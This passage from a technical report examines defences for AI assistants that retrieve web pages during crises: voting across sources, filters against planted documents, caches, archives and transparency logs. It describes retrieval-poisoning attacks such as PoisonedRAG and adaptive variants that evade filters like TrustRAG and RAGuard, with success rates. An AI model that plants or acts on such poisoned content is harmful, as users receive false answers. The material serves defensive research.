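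The count also ignores the age of each page. Suppose four pages from yesterday list the bridge as open, and one notice from an hour ago reports that it has fallen. Counting gives the wrong answer, four to one, and treats the only true report as it would treat a planted one. A person would look at the dates, but RobustRAG deliberately doesn't rely on them, because an attacker can put any date on a page and a method that trusted dates would lose the guarantee. Ignoring dates makes the method much better suited to questions whose answers rarely change than to breaking news.

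Reading the passages separately does not make the answers fully independent, because the same model reads them all. If it misunderstands Hindi place names, it may misread all six passages in the same way. Questions that need facts from two pages are also difficult, such as which open bridge lies on the shortest route out of town. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested their own simplified version of RobustRAG on questions of this kind, and at first it got only 5% right. With a better setting it got 67% right in a smaller test, and attacks succeeded 3% of the time. They could not fully explain the difference, so neither accuracy figure is very reliable, but anyone using the method would have to tune it carefully. Their version also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, compared with one for an ordinary system.

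Finally, the published guarantee can be calculated only for test questions, where the correct answer is already known, so someone who asks about the bridge cannot find out whether their question is among the 38%.

### Why five sources can count as one

Comparing sources works because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose five sources each have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether the bridge is standing, and the system takes the majority view. The majority is wrong if at least three are wrong:

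- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- all five wrong: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

If five independent sources each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is 5.8%, so relying on the majority cuts the risk of error by more than two thirds. If all five copied one report, they are right or wrong together, and the risk stays at 20%. Fewer than five copies can also be enough to remove the benefit.

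| Five sources, each wrong 20% of the time | Chance that the majority is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| All independent | 5.8% |
| Two share an origin, the other three are independent | 10.4% |
| Three share an origin, the other two are independent | 20% |

In the last row, the three copies outvote the two independent sources every time, so the independent sources might as well not be there.

The benefit also depends on each source being right more often than not. If each early report has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of five independent reports is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than picking one at random.

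Honest copying is common, as when newspapers reprint agency reports. An attacker's pages are worse than ordinary copies, partly because the attacker decides when they are wrong. A record of being right 80% of the time is therefore no evidence that they are right today. A group of sites could copy accurate news for a year, then publish a false report on the day the attacker needs it to be believed.

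Second, coordinated pages agree more closely than honest ones. In the first hours after a bridge collapse, honest reporters might report nine, twelve and fifteen deaths because they spoke to different officials. An attacker can plant three pages that all give forty. A system that picks the most common answer would choose forty, and RobustRAG's keyword count would also favour it.

How well comparing sources works depends on how hard it is for an attacker to add another source that supports the false claim. Adding a page to a site the attacker already runs takes almost no effort, and setting up a new site takes little more. Breaking into another newspaper is much harder, although the Ghostwriter operation of February 2021 placed one false story in three genuine Polish sources. A system that counts separate publishers with a history of original reporting is therefore considerably harder to fool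 than one that counts pages.

### Looking for a common origin

A system should therefore try to work out which sources are really the same one before it counts them. Most published methods look for similar text. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, for example, sort the retrieved passages into clusters by meaning and wording, and treat a tight cluster as a possible sign of planted material. This works very well against crude attacks such as PoisonedRAG, which succeeded only about 2% of the time against each defense in Chen's tests on questions that require combining facts.

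Chen and colleagues then planted passages that supported the same false answer but did not resemble each other. The attack's success rate rose to 29% against TrustRAG and 26% against SeCon-RAG, and to between 36% and 38% when the attacker had access to the inner workings of the search model. The filters still stopped most of the attacks, and the test covered only 100 questions from each of two sets. But the result shows that differences between passages are poor evidence that their sources are independent, especially now that anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a text in different styles.

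Resemblance between documents isn't evidence of bad faith either. Twenty newspapers that print a true agency report about the bridge would form a tight cluster. A system should count them as one source, but if it discards them all as suspicious, it loses the best report available.

Other evidence is harder to fake. Company registrations and hosting records connected the sites of the Pravda network, and software could check some of these records before a crisis. A system could also follow links and credits back to the first publisher, so that ten articles citing the transport ministry count as one statement from the ministry, not ten confirmations. It could compare how sites behave over many questions, since two sites that repeatedly publish the same obscure claims within minutes of each other are probably connected, even if the wording differs. Xu and colleagues recommend work that uses records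 of where documents came from and patterns across questions instead of unusual text.

That would require researchers to test defences differently. Almost half of the attack studies in Xu's survey concern attacks with broad aims, such as shifting answers to many future questions about a topic. Only two of the defence studies offer protection on that scale, and both deal with leaks of private data. A defence that examines one question at a time can't detect that the same two sites always agree.

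Some systems instead weight each source by its credibility. This reduces the influence of new sites an attacker has set up, but it has the weaknesses of source ratings described earlier.

A sensible rule would be to group sources by likely origin, give each group one vote, and treat sources as connected when in doubt. The drawback is that the count will often be small. Of ten pages about the bridge, six might repeat the agency, three might quote the ministry, and one might come from a local reporter who went to look. That makes three votes, or two if the agency also relied on the ministry. The assistant would do better to give the user that count than to claim that ten sources agree.

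### Filters that remove suspicious documents

Filters are meant to remove planted documents before the model reads them. TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, uses up to three checks. The first groups the retrieved documents by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second looks for surface features that known planted documents share. The third, which is optional, uses a model to judge whether each document contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

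On three sets of questions, the first two checks cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. On two of the sets, the system answered correctly almost as often as it did without an attack. On the other set, which requires combining facts, it answered 58% of questions correctly instead of 74%. These checks take a fraction of a second. The tests used GPT-3.5, an old model, but both checks run before the model receives any input.

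Bin Munir and colleagues report several limits of TRIS. Most of the benefit came from the second check, which attackers can evade if they know about it. Attacks that evaded it succeeded 32% of the time on one set of questions and 44% on another. Adding the third check reduced the 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Against an attacker who knew the inner workings of the search model, the best combination of checks still let 28% of attacks through. The researchers have not tested attackers who know every detail of the filter, and TRIS has no proof like RobustRAG's.

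The defense also needs many documents. Attacks succeeded 3% to 4% of the time when it had ten or more documents to compare, but 85% to 93% of the time when it had only five, because the groups were too small to be informative. An assistant looking for news of a bridge that collapsed this morning may not find ten relevant documents.

The third check raises a further problem for news because it compares documents with the model's memory. The researchers tried it on ten questions about events too recent to be in that memory. It made no judgement on any of them and removed none of the 50 honest documents, while the other two checks caught all 30 planted ones. This is encouraging, but these questions were the easy case because the model had no memory that could conflict with the documents. In the bridge example, the model's memory is that the bridge is standing, much as ChatGPT and Perplexity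 had outdated information about Maduro. TRIS is supposed to keep a document that shows signs of a genuine update, but these ten questions do not show whether it would.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that needs no memory of the right answer. The model first answers the question with all five retrieved documents, then answers it five more times, leaving out a different document each time. If leaving out one document changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain, the filter removes that document. This takes six times as much computing as a normal answer.

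No attack succeeded against the filter in Kumar's tests, but the attacks were weak, succeeding only 3% to 10% of the time with no defence and an ordinary search model. Each test also had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, so zero successes can't rule out a true success rate of a few percent. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tried the filter against PoisonedRAG, and they leave jamming out of its scope.

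They also identify the filter's main weakness. If two planted documents make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the false answer in place because the other still supports it, so the filter flags neither. Removing suspect documents one at a time and checking again might help, but they have not measured this. Coordinated pages defeat this filter for much the same reason that they win a majority vote.

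A second, unrelated filter, also called RAGuard, looks for unusual text and suspiciously close matches to the question. Chen and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time against this filter, but their own attack succeeded 57% to 70% of the time. A low success rate for a known attack is evidently a poor guide to how well a filter will stop a new one. Xu and colleagues found that few defence studies include attackers who know about the defence, so many other published success rates may be similarly unreliable.

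Kumar's filter can also remove the document that the user most needs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an honest page with a fact found on no other page can have the same effect on the answer as a planted one. If four older pages list the bridge as open and the town's new notice says that it has fallen, the filter may delete the notice because leaving it out changes the answer. A system could instead keep the suspect page and warn the model that only one source supports its claim. A false page could then still mislead the model, but the model would still have the town's notice.

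## Copies, caches and archives as a reserve

Comparing sources and filtering out planted pages work only if some genuine pages still load. When a town's website is down, an hour-old copy may be the only way to read its notice about a bridge. Website operators, librarians and governments have long kept copies to protect against outages, lost files and war, and AI companies now keep copies of web pages too.

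### Caches that cover a short outage

A cache is a temporary store of pages that people have recently requested. Browsers keep one, as do companies such as Cloudflare. Each page can carry a time limit, after which the cache requests a new version from the website. If the website fails at that moment, the cache may pass on the error even though it still holds a readable copy of the page. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) sets out a rule that lets the cache serve the old copy instead.

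In Nottingham's example, a cache treats a page as fresh for 600 seconds and can serve it for another 1,200 if the website fails. If the cache requests a new version after 900 seconds and gets an error, it serves the old page and labels it with its age. After 1,800 seconds, it has to pass on the error. The website's operator sets both limits, so a transport ministry could allow a week for the history of its bridges and ten minutes for the list of open bridges.

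Resolvers, the servers that look up websites' numerical addresses, also store recent answers. *When the Dike Breaks* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2018) studies how well this protects users when an attack overloads the servers that hold the original records. When resolvers had already stored the answers, about half of users' computers got through outages shorter than the storage time. Stored answers and repeated queries together helped up to half get through longer attacks that blocked 90% of queries. But stored answers did not help about 30% of the computers, and the repeated queries raised traffic to the overloaded servers by up to eight times.

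Some AI products now search stored pages instead of the live web. *Web Search*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a tool that answers models' queries from a snapshot of the web inside AWS's own data centres. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a store of pages by default, and OpenAI offers "offline" search to some organisations that use ChatGPT. The two companies present these products mainly as ways to protect customers' data and reduce contact with malicious pages. The products would also let an assistant read a stored copy of a town's page while the town's server was down.

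A stored copy helps only if the page is in the store. OpenAI warns in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* that new or rarely visited pages may be missing. A small town's notice on the morning of a collapse is both new and rarely visited. If AWS's store lacks a page, the model may tell the user so or "build a response based on the best information it has". Building a response that way could produce outdated answers like those ChatGPT and Perplexity gave about Maduro.

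### Full copies of reference sites

Wikimedia regularly publishes dumps, which are files containing the text of all its public wikis. Other institutions host mirrors, which are full copies of the dumps on separate machines. Wikimedia's download page is also available from a mirror at Clarkson University in New York State. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation decided in January 2026 to publish the dumps only once a month, dropping the mid-month updates.

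Kiwix, a nonprofit, packages websites for people with slow internet connections or none. Its full copy of Wikipedia, with pictures, is a single 119 GB file by Kiwix's count, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kiwix also makes a version without images, about 75% smaller, and one with only the introductions and fact boxes, about 95% smaller. The files can't be partly updated, so Kiwix has to rebuild the whole file for each new edition, and users have to download it all again. Bugs have delayed the English edition at least once.

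Kiwix also copies official sites. A German university's server lists Kiwix files of Ready.gov, the US government's site of emergency advice, and of part of the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The newest Ready.gov copy listed dates from December 2024, although there are copies of other sites from August 2025. Advice on what to do in a flood changes slowly, so the Ready.gov copy could still be useful, but it could not show which roads are currently under water.

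### Copies that repair one another

Stored files can decay, and an intruder can alter them. LOCKSS, a library programme that began at Stanford University, deals with this by having libraries compare their copies. The name stands for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe". According to LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the protocol published by CLOCKSS, an archive that uses the same software, a check works roughly like this:

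1. One library's computer picks a collection at random and invites a random sample of the other computers that hold it to vote.
2. It sends each voter a new random number. The voter combines this number with its files to calculate a short code, so it has to read the files again and can't reuse an old answer.
3. If the votes overwhelmingly match the first computer's own copy, it keeps that copy.
4. If they overwhelmingly disagree with it, the computer fetches a replacement from the publisher or another library.
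5. If the votes are scattered, no computer changes anything and a person investigates.

Comparing two copies can show that something has changed, but not which copy is wrong. With three, a majority vote can identify the wrong one. LOCKSS recommends at least four, because one will often be unavailable. An attacker can try to overload the voting. LOCKSS researchers found that about 50 hostile computers could abuse an earlier version of the protocol, and designed defences against this.

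Voting protects a collection from changes made after the libraries collected it, but does not test whether the publisher's page was true. If most of the libraries had collected a Lithuanian newspaper's site during the few minutes it carried a planted story, they would all vote for the forgery. The computers would then treat any other library's genuine copy as damaged and replace it.

Voting also suits pages that rarely change, such as journal articles and laws. Honest copies of a list of open bridges that is updated hourly would differ because the libraries made them at different times. An AI company could still use voting for such a list if it stored each hourly version separately and compared only copies of the same version.

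### Pages that survived a removal

On 31 January 2025 the CDC took down web pages and datasets on subjects including HIV and adolescent health, to comply with President Trump's order against "gender ideology". On 11 February, after a group of doctors sued, a federal judge ordered the government to restore pages. In the eleven days between, people could still read many of the missing pages in the Wayback Machine, and volunteers had saved copies of datasets. The case shows that independent copies can keep information available after its owner withdraws it, although it involved no attacker and did not concern AI systems.

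Archives also help people who have lost their own material. In an interview excerpted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), director Mark Graham recalled a senior researcher telling him that the Wayback Machine held items the researcher's team could no longer find in its own archives.

An archived copy of a page survives no matter why the publisher removed the original. When an editor deletes a planted story, the archived version remains, just as the CDC's pages did. An assistant that finds a page in an archive but not on the live site therefore can't assume somebody suppressed the truth. It should tell the user that the publisher has taken the page down and, if it can find out, why.

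### State registers held abroad

Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. The two countries' prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. According to OECD OPSI, it covers the land, population and business registers and the State Gazette, the official record of Estonian laws. Estonia controls its part of the data centre, and that part has the same immunity as an embassy.

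The attacks of 2007 were one reason for the project. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* reports that Estonia had no paper backup for much of its government, and describes tests in which officials moved critical services to the cloud and back. According to e-Estonia, the government's promotional site, the Luxembourg centre can run the most critical services as well as store backups.

This makes the arrangement much more useful than a set of backup tapes. If Tallinn's data centres failed, an AI system checking whether an Estonian company exists might get the answer from Luxembourg, if the government had opened a public service there. The population register would rightly stay closed. Distance protects the copies from a missile or a cut cable in Estonia, but offers less protection from an intruder who steals the password of an official with access to both sites.

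### How much three copies help

Suppose a lookup needs a search index, a network connection and the ministry's website, and each works 99% of the time. If they fail independently, the lookup succeeds 97.0% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). Each extra service it needs makes failure more likely.

Copies make a source more available, because one working copy is enough. If three independent copies are each up 99% of the time, all three are down together for one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

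If half of each copy's downtime comes from a shared failure, such as a fault at the one cloud company that hosts them all, then no copy is available 0.5% of the time. The chance of all three failing separately at the same moment adds almost nothing, so availability falls to about 99.5%.

| Arrangement | Works | Failures in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One service | 99% | 88 hours |
| Lookup that needs three services | 97.0% | 260 hours |
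| The same lookup, with three independent copies of the website | 98.0% | 174 hours |
| Three independent copies of one source | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| Three copies, with half of the downtime shared | 99.5% | 44 hours |

If the copies share half of their downtime, adding a third saves only about 13 minutes a year, and even a hundred copies would leave the source unavailable for 44 hours. Reducing the shared portion to a tenth would cut that to about nine hours. An operator with three copies at one hosting company should therefore move one to another company before buying a fourth. The third row of the table also shows that mirroring a website is not enough, because the lookup still needs the search index and the network.

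Copies can fail together for reasons other than shared hosting. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that relying on a single piece of software, hardware platform, organisation or group of staff for every copy puts all the copies at risk. LOCKSS itself has this problem, since a serious bug in its software could affect many libraries at once.

These percentages describe accidents, which are spread over the year. An attacker would try to time the 44 hours to do the most damage. Three copies with different owners still help, because the attacker has to disable each one, but nobody can estimate the chance of success during a war from a table of ordinary faults.

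### Copies that an AI system can query

A copy on a disk in a library does not help an assistant that has a few seconds to answer. Somebody first has to load it into a database or search index, connect that to the assistant, and pay for enough servers to handle the demand. A Wikipedia dump, for example, contains the source text of the articles but no service for querying it.

Security rules can also stop a model from opening a copy that is already online. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude can open only addresses that the user, a search or another tool has supplied. This makes it harder for a malicious page to trick Claude into sending out private data hidden in a web address. But if the ministry's page fails, Claude cannot work out an archived copy's address for itself and then open it. Search engines seldom list the Wayback Machine's copies, so a search may not supply the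 address either. A developer could solve this safely by giving Claude a list of approved copies in advance.

Unused reserves tend to fail when they are needed. LOCKSS argues that an archive closed until an emergency gives little assurance that its contents are available or correct. An AI company could send a small share of ordinary questions to its copies every day and compare the answers with those from the live sites. This would reveal broken copies early and show how many questions the reserve could handle.

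### Publishers that refuse copying

Some news publishers limit the Internet Archive's access because they fear AI scraping. The New York Times blocks the Archive's crawlers outright, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Guardian still lets the crawler in but keeps its content out of the Archive's API, the route software would normally use, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

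The Internet Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers and limits automated use. This should reassure publishers somewhat, although they have to take the Archive's word for how well the limits work. The limits could also stop an assistant with many users from relying on the Archive during an outage.

Publishers can also withdraw permission for copies that already exist. Around the end of 2024, WikiHow, a site of practical instructions, asked Kiwix to remove its content, apparently because AI developers were harvesting it. Kiwix deleted the files and has no plans to restore them. AI companies' own stores have similar gaps. OpenAI, for example, lists crawler blocks among the reasons its offline search may lack a page. Reputable newspapers block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, so their pages are less likely to have a backup in an outage.

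A narrower permission might satisfy both sides. A newspaper could allow an AI company to use stored copies of its emergency coverage, up to a certain age, only while its own site is down. Nottingham's rule already gives ordinary caches a similar instruction. The newspaper would lose few readers, since nobody could visit its site then. It would still have to trust the AI company not to use the copies for anything else, which many publishers would refuse to do.

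An independent library could hold the copies instead. CLOCKSS, which libraries and publishers govern together, does something similar for scholarly work. It keeps its collection closed and opens an item only when nobody can get it elsewhere and the board has approved its release. That process suits a journal whose publisher has gone out of business, but a board could not meet fast enough to help check reports of a bridge collapse. A news archive would need to open automatically when several independent monitors detected that a site was down.

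### Choosing the age of a copy by topic

The safe age of a copy depends on how often the fact it records changes. If changes come at random, on average once every T days, the chance that a copy t days old is out of date is 1 − e^(−t/T), or roughly t/T when the risk is small. A system could choose the risk it will accept, say 1%, and calculate the oldest copy it may use. The change rates in this table are illustrative.

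| Question | Average time between changes | Oldest copy with a 1% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did the bridge open? | Practically never changes | Any age |
| Who is the town's mayor? | Five years | 18 days |
| Which lanes are closed for roadworks? | One week | 1.7 hours |
| Is the bridge open, during heavy shelling? | One day | 14 minutes |

A monthly Wikipedia dump is fine for the first question, slightly too old for the second by the end of the month, and close to useless for the last two.

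The rate at which facts change can rise overnight. In peacetime a bridge may stay open for years, so a month-old copy of a page about it would nearly always be right. On the first morning of a war, relying on that copy is dangerous, but a system with one fixed age limit for information about bridges would still trust it. The system should shorten its limits at signs of a crisis, such as an official warning or a sudden rise in questions about a town, before its copies become outdated.

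Users also need to know the copy's date. Ordinary caches label old pages with their age, and Anthropic's fetch tool returns the time it retrieved a page. Without a retrieval time, a model can't warn users that its evidence is old. OpenAI says its offline results may not include one, and advises customers to use other sources when they need proof that a page was current.

*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, written by a developer for the Japanese technology company Classmethod, describes how Claude kept giving an outdated limit for a software product and attributing it to the official documentation. Claude linked to the correct page, but the page had a newer figure. Changing the model made no difference, and the developer thought an old cached copy was the most likely cause. This is one person's report, but the explanation is plausible because Anthropic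 warns that the tool may return an older version of a page. Anthropic gives programmers a setting that bypasses the cache, but the developer could not find one in the ordinary Claude app.

Giving the retrieval time is not enough, since a copy saved a minute ago may contain an old notice. A useful answer would also say when the information dates from: "The ministry's site is not responding. A copy saved at 09:40 today lists the bridge as open, based on an inspection yesterday evening."

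### What frequent refreshing costs

Refreshing a copy every ten minutes instead of once a day requires 144 times as many visits to the site. A large news agency would hardly notice, but museum-digital and Wikidata have already struggled with automated traffic. Sites can reduce the load by publishing a short list of recent changes, so that crawlers fetch only the pages that have changed.

A mirror that refreshes often is more likely to copy a planted story before editors delete it. If the mirror keeps only the newest version, it overwrites the last version without the story. Attackers can also plant instructions in live pages for a model to follow. OpenAI says that Codex's cache of pages reduces exposure to such instructions, but still advises developers to treat the results as untrusted.

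A mirror could accept a change only after it has stayed up for an hour, much as an assistant could prefer settled versions of Wikipedia articles. This would have kept out the short-lived Lithuanian forgeries, but it would also delay a true report of a collapsed bridge while people might be driving towards it.

Keeping several versions is better, and text takes little storage. The system can read the newest page immediately and compare it with earlier ones. If the ministry's list showed the bridge as open at every check for a month but as destroyed at a check ten minutes ago, the assistant can report the change, give both times and look for another source. When the ministry or a newspaper announces that somebody hacked its site, the system can go back to the last version from before the break-in. To do that, it has to know when the break-in began. In Qatar, investigators dated the intrusion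 to more than a month before anyone saw the false report.

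## Public logs that expose forged or changed records

An earlier version of a page helps only if nobody has tampered with the saved copy, and the operator of archive.today altered some of the pages saved there. Browser makers faced a similar problem in 2011 with certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. They came to rely on public logs, whose operators can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. Software developers have since adopted the idea, and it could also work for some of the evidence that AI systems use.

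### What a website certificate proves

When a browser opens the transport ministry's site, it must verify that it has reached the ministry and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The site presents a certificate, which links its address to a public key. The ministry keeps the matching private key secret, and the browser uses the public key to check that the computer at the other end holds the private one.

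An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate. It is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking them to add a random value to the address's domain records. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority is enough to put the ministry's identity at risk.

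### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world trusted. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the report of the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The investigators identified 531 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses, and could not rule out others.

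Attackers used that certificate against people in Iran. False domain records probably sent the victims to an impostor server, and the certificate made their browsers accept it. The attackers could then read Gmail messages and collect passwords. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server received such requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

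DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google. It also kept the breach secret, as Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts. The breach became public in late August because somebody in Iran got a browser warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used, a protection few other websites had.

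Google had no public record to check for false certificates in its name. DigiNotar stored its own records on servers that the intruder controlled, and somebody had tampered with them, so investigators could not treat a lack of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened.

### Certificate Transparency, step by step

Certificate Transparency puts the record outside the authority's control. Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, published the original specification. Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes the usual procedure, which for the ministry would go like this:

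1. The ministry asks a certificate authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the ministry controls the address.
2. The authority prepares a draft with a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. It sends the draft to several public logs. Each log's server immediately returns a signed and dated promise to add the draft within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate and gives it to the ministry.
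5. Each log adds the draft to its records, and its operator signs a short code that depends on every entry so far.
6. When somebody visits the ministry's site, the browser looks for valid promises from at least two logs. If they are missing, it refuses the connection.
7. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert the ministry to any certificate for its address. If the ministry did not request one, it can ask the authority to revoke it.

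Under these rules, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged, and Google could have seen a logged certificate within about a day instead of seven weeks.

The promise in step 3 lets a website use its certificate before the log publishes it. But a false certificate can also work for up to a day before it appears in public. An attack as short as the first Softaculous hijack could end before a slow log published the certificate.

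Browser makers took years to enforce the system fully. Firefox began requiring the promises on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025) and on Android with release 145 (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*, 2026). DigiCert, a large certificate authority, used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs, but a Chrome policy ended that option for publicly trusted certificates on 1 June 2026.

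### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Certificate logs use SHA-256, a method that produces 32-byte hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, though older methods have failed. Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers broke it in 2017.

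An operator could publish one hash of the entire log, but anyone who wanted to check a single entry would have to download everything. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries separately, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. Here is a log with four entries, where H(x, y) means the hash of x and y joined together:

```
                  root = H(P, Q)
                 /              \
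        P = H(a, b)            Q = H(c, d)
         /       \              /       \
   a = H(1)   b = H(2)    c = H(3)   d = H(4)
       |          |           |          |
    entry 1    entry 2     entry 3    entry 4
```

Suppose entry 3 is the ministry's certificate. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies two hashes, d and P. The person checking hashes the certificate to get c, combines c with d to get Q, and combines P with Q to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator signed, the certificate is in the log. A forged certificate would change c, and therefore Q and the root. To make the forgery fit, the operator would have to find a false value for d or P that still produced the signed root, which would mean breaking the hash method.

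The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A proof for N entries therefore needs log₂ N hashes, rounded up.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

English Wikipedia passed its billionth edit in 2021. A proof that a log of all its edits included a particular revision would take only about a kilobyte.

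### Catching an operator who rewrites history

An operator could prove today that an entry is in the log and remove it tomorrow. A consistency proof exposes this. Suppose a monitor first checked the example log when it held only entries 1 and 2, and saved the root, P. The log now has four entries, and the operator supplies the hash Q. The monitor combines P with Q and compares the result with the new root. If somebody had changed entry 1 in the meantime, the two would not match. Other log sizes need more hashes, but the specification's upper limit for a billion entries is 31.

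A dishonest operator could also keep two logs. To help an impostor deceive one AI company, for example, the operator of a certificate log could show the company a log that contains the impostor's certificate and show the ministry's monitor a log without it. Each log would pass every test when checked on its own.

The weakness of this trick is that the operator has to sign both roots. If the company and the monitor ever compare roots, they can prove the misconduct by showing two different signed roots for the same number of entries. Cox adds that the operator would have to keep showing the company the false log forever, because the company's software saves the last root and requires every later log to include it.

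Someone still has to compare the signed roots that a log gives to different users. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to exchange these roots, but left the method for a later document. Newer logs use witnesses, which are independent organisations that countersign a root only if it is consistent with the last one they saw from that log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small witness devices run by trusted custodians. Witnesses do not examine the entries, so they would countersign a log that contained forged entries as long as everyone saw the same ones.

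The number of witnesses a reader requires matters too. In the example in Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, two of three witnesses must sign. Any two pairs share a witness, so the operator could get two conflicting logs signed only if at least one witness cheated. If a reader accepts any three of ten witnesses, three could sign one log and three others could sign a conflicting one. Valsorda's remedy is to give monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of three must then include one of the eight.

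Browsers currently rely on the logs' promises and do not check that a certificate is in the tree. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, says that Chrome's planned replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates, will build transparency into issuing certificates. The replacement is also meant to keep certificates small once they need signatures that quantum computers cannot break.

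### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said someone had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It put the certificates in the public logs, where anyone could have found them.

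More than 18 months passed before anyone drew attention to the certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) dates the first public mention to 1 September 2025, on the technology forum Hacker News. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's official channel, but staff misjudged both reports. The right team learned of it from a public mailing list on 3 September, and Fina revoked the last certificates the next morning.

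Cloudflare operates certificate logs and sells a service that monitors them for customers, but the service did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses like 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review every alert by hand. It has since stopped emailing customers about certificates it issues for them, which should make the remaining alerts easier to take seriously.

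Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would also have had to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1 and find a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not. The certificates probably did no harm, but the case shows that a public log achieves little if nobody checks it.

The discovery also took some luck. Most programs that connect to resolvers do not require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these out without causing an error. AI assistants may also accept unlogged certificates, because they fetch pages with their own software, and most general-purpose programming libraries do not check for proof that a certificate was submitted to a log. An assistant built on one of these libraries could accept a false certificate that Chrome would reject. AI companies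 could add this check now without publishers' cooperation.

### Logs for software

Programmers who use the language Go download shared code from thousands of sources. An attacker who broke into one could give a victim a different version from the one everybody else had inspected. Cox and Valsorda designed a public log to prevent this in *Proposal* (2019). It records the name, version number and hash of every public package. Before using a package for the first time, the programmer's computer checks the downloaded code against the log. Go has made this check by default since version 1.13.

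Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads." A computer can test this without knowing who wrote the code or whether it is any good. The server storing the package can still fail or refuse to send it, but it can no longer substitute different code without being detected.

Another option considered was having three or five organisations vouch for each version and accepting the majority's answer. This would have cost more, and an attacker who controlled a majority could have used that power rarely enough to escape notice, whereas a log leaves evidence of each use.

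If the computer cannot reach the log, the download stops. This is inconvenient, but if the download continued, an attacker could defeat the check by blocking access to the log.

A malicious imitation of a popular database package circulated for more than three years despite the log. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how the attacker published it in November 2021, waited until Go's servers had copied it, and then replaced the public source code with a harmless version. People who inspected that source found nothing wrong, while Go's servers kept distributing the malicious copy. The servers gave everyone the same code, as the design intended. Google later removed the package, according to *Typosquat Supply Chain Attack Targets Go Developers*. The permanent copy preserved evidence that the attacker had erased elsewhere.

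Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, keeps a public log of signatures that show which account or automated system produced a file. In May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the project's own build process for a widely used set of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the process produced 84 malicious files with valid signatures. Their records correctly named the project and the system that had built them, so checking either would have found nothing wrong. A forged story published through a newspaper's own editorial system would carry a valid signature for the same reason.

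SLSA, a project that sets standards for such records, suggests that independent groups rebuild programs from the source code and compare the results. A news story has no source code, so the closest equivalent is for a second reporter to go and look at the bridge.

### Signed photographs and video

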